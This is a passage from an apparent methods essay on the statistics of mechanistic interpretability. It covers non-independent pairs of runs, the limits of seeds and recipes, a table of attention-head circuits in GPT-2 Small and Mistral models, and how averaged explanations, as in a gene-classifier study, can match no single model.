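Comparing runs in pairs can cause the same problem. Five networks form ten pairs, but each network appears in four of them. Suppose four of the networks have circuits that overlap by 0.9 with one another, and the fifth overlaps with each of them by only 0.3. The average over the ten pairs is 0.66. It rises to 0.90 if we leave out the fifth network and falls to 0.60 if we leave out any of the others. Reporting this range shows how much the average depends on a single run, which a standard error that treats the ten pairs as independent observations would hide.

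Trott ran a regression on the correlations between all 630 pairs of his 36 Pythia models. His conclusion that seeds of the same size develop more similarly than models of different sizes is probably right, but his standard errors, about 0.002, are likely too small because the regression treats the pairs as independent even though each model appears in 35 of them. One solution is to use each seed in only one pair, as Truong did for the chimeras. Another is to shuffle the labels of whole networks, as Truong and Phan did.

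The word "seed" can also mislead, because it does not always refer to training. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the seed picks the sample of prompts. Anani and colleagues ran their certification procedure with 40 seeds on each of 100 image classes, changing which examples the procedure deleted but keeping the image network the same. Even for the least stable classes, every pair of circuits overlapped by more than 0.95.

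Fine-tuned models are harder to count as independent samples. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one pretrained model ten times with different seeds and finds the same induction circuit in all ten. If the circuit formed during pretraining, the researcher has seen it survive fine-tuning ten times but form only once, so the sample size is ten for a claim about fine-tuning from this starting point and one for a claim about pretraining. Juneja and colleagues' clusters show that fine-tuning can itself make copies of one model differ. Checkpoints from a single run are not independent either, though their circuits can differ. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, one GPT-2 model went from needing two heads to three and back to two late in training, at a threshold of 0.95.

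### Five seeds of one recipe

However many seeds are trained, the results support conclusions only about the training recipe they share. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compared OpenAI's GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification with five models of the same size from Stanford's Mistral project, which were trained with one recipe and differed only in seed. For each model, the table shows the highest success rate reached by any two heads and by any three, and the number of heads needed to exceed each of two thresholds.

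| Model | Task accuracy | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral, seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral, seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral, seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

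At a threshold of 0.9, all five Mistral models needed two heads, which suggests that most models from that recipe would. GPT-2 Small is an exception, and its best pair works only about half as often as the best pair in any Mistral model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small on different data, and the Mistral models also rescale the attention scores in each layer. The difference in recipe is the most likely explanation, but with only one model from OpenAI's recipe, we cannot rule out an unusual seed.

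The number of heads needed exaggerates some differences between models and hides others. Two Mistral models need a third head when the success-rate threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but their best pairs had only just passed at 0.9, with success rates of 0.907 and 0.905. Certifying that two heads were enough at 0.9 took a median of 391 experiments for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. The best success rate for each circuit size, which the paper reports, is more informative than a single number of heads.

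The positions of the heads carry over better. In each Mistral model, one head of the best pair is in layer 8 (counting from 0) and the other is in layer 9 or 10. In GPT-2 Small, two of the three heads are in layer 8 and one is in layer 7. All six models therefore have at least one of these heads in layer 8, but this pattern was noticed only after the results were in, so a fair test would need new seeds.

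The audits of instruction-tuned models have the opposite limitation, because they vary the size but not the seed. To recall capitals, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion need exactly three. With one run of each size, the difference could come from size or from chance. Separating the two requires several seeds for each of several recipes, as in Bali and colleagues' experiment. A researcher with 12 runs who wants to generalise across recipes will usually learn more from four recipes with three seeds each than from 12 seeds of one recipe.

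### Averages that describe no network

Researchers often summarise a sample of trained networks by averaging. This works if the runs are variations on one solution, but not if they are a mixture of several. Nanda and colleagues' five main transformers used 17 frequencies between them, so their average spectrum would show a network that adds with all 17, most of them weak, unlike any of the five.

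Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, asked whether any single model supports the average explanation. Bensmail trained 10,000 simple classifiers to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 strengths of weight penalty on each of 100 splits of the patients. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but relied on different genes. Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the gene scores of 100 models and reported the top 50 genes.

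No single model contained the whole reported list. The closest match typically contained 41 or 42 of the 50 genes, depending on how Bensmail scored them. The average is a fair approximation to one model here, though not to one that the researcher chose. But 43 of the 50 lists combined genes typical of strong and weak penalties more fully than any of the models behind them. HMGCS2, a gene typical of strongly penalised models, appeared in none of the 50 lists.

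The average did much worse on a reconstruction of a published study that used gene activity to predict whether tumours resist radiation. Bensmail refitted the model on 20 resamples of the 915 tumour samples. The closest refit's top 50 genes included only 23 of the 50 on the averaged list, and no gene on that list was in the top 50 of all 20 refits. The choice of patients used to calculate the scores did not cause this disagreement. Scoring one model on two separate groups of 40 patients gave gene lists that overlapped by 0.89, while scoring two models on the same 40 patients gave an overlap of 0.11.

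These classifiers have no circuits, and the differences between them came from the weight penalty or the training data, not the seed. Bensmail also trained deep networks that differed only in their seeds. In most splits, one scoring method gave genes scores in the opposite direction for two to seven networks out of 100, although these were as accurate as the rest. The average similarity between networks was still 0.86, so it did not reveal the minority. The reversal may be only gauge freedom, because the scores explained one of the network's two outputs, and adding the same function to both outputs changes that explanation without changing any predicted probability. A second method, which explained the probabilities, found only one group of networks.

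Keeping only the parts that recur in most runs avoids some of these problems but can produce a circuit that no network has. Suppose a circuit has four components, and each of four runs lacks a different one. Each component appears in 75% of the runs, so a rule that keeps anything found in at least 70% would keep all four, yet no run contains all four. Bensmail makes the same point about lists of genes. To check a consensus circuit, a researcher can ablate everything outside it in each network separately and report how many networks can still do the task.
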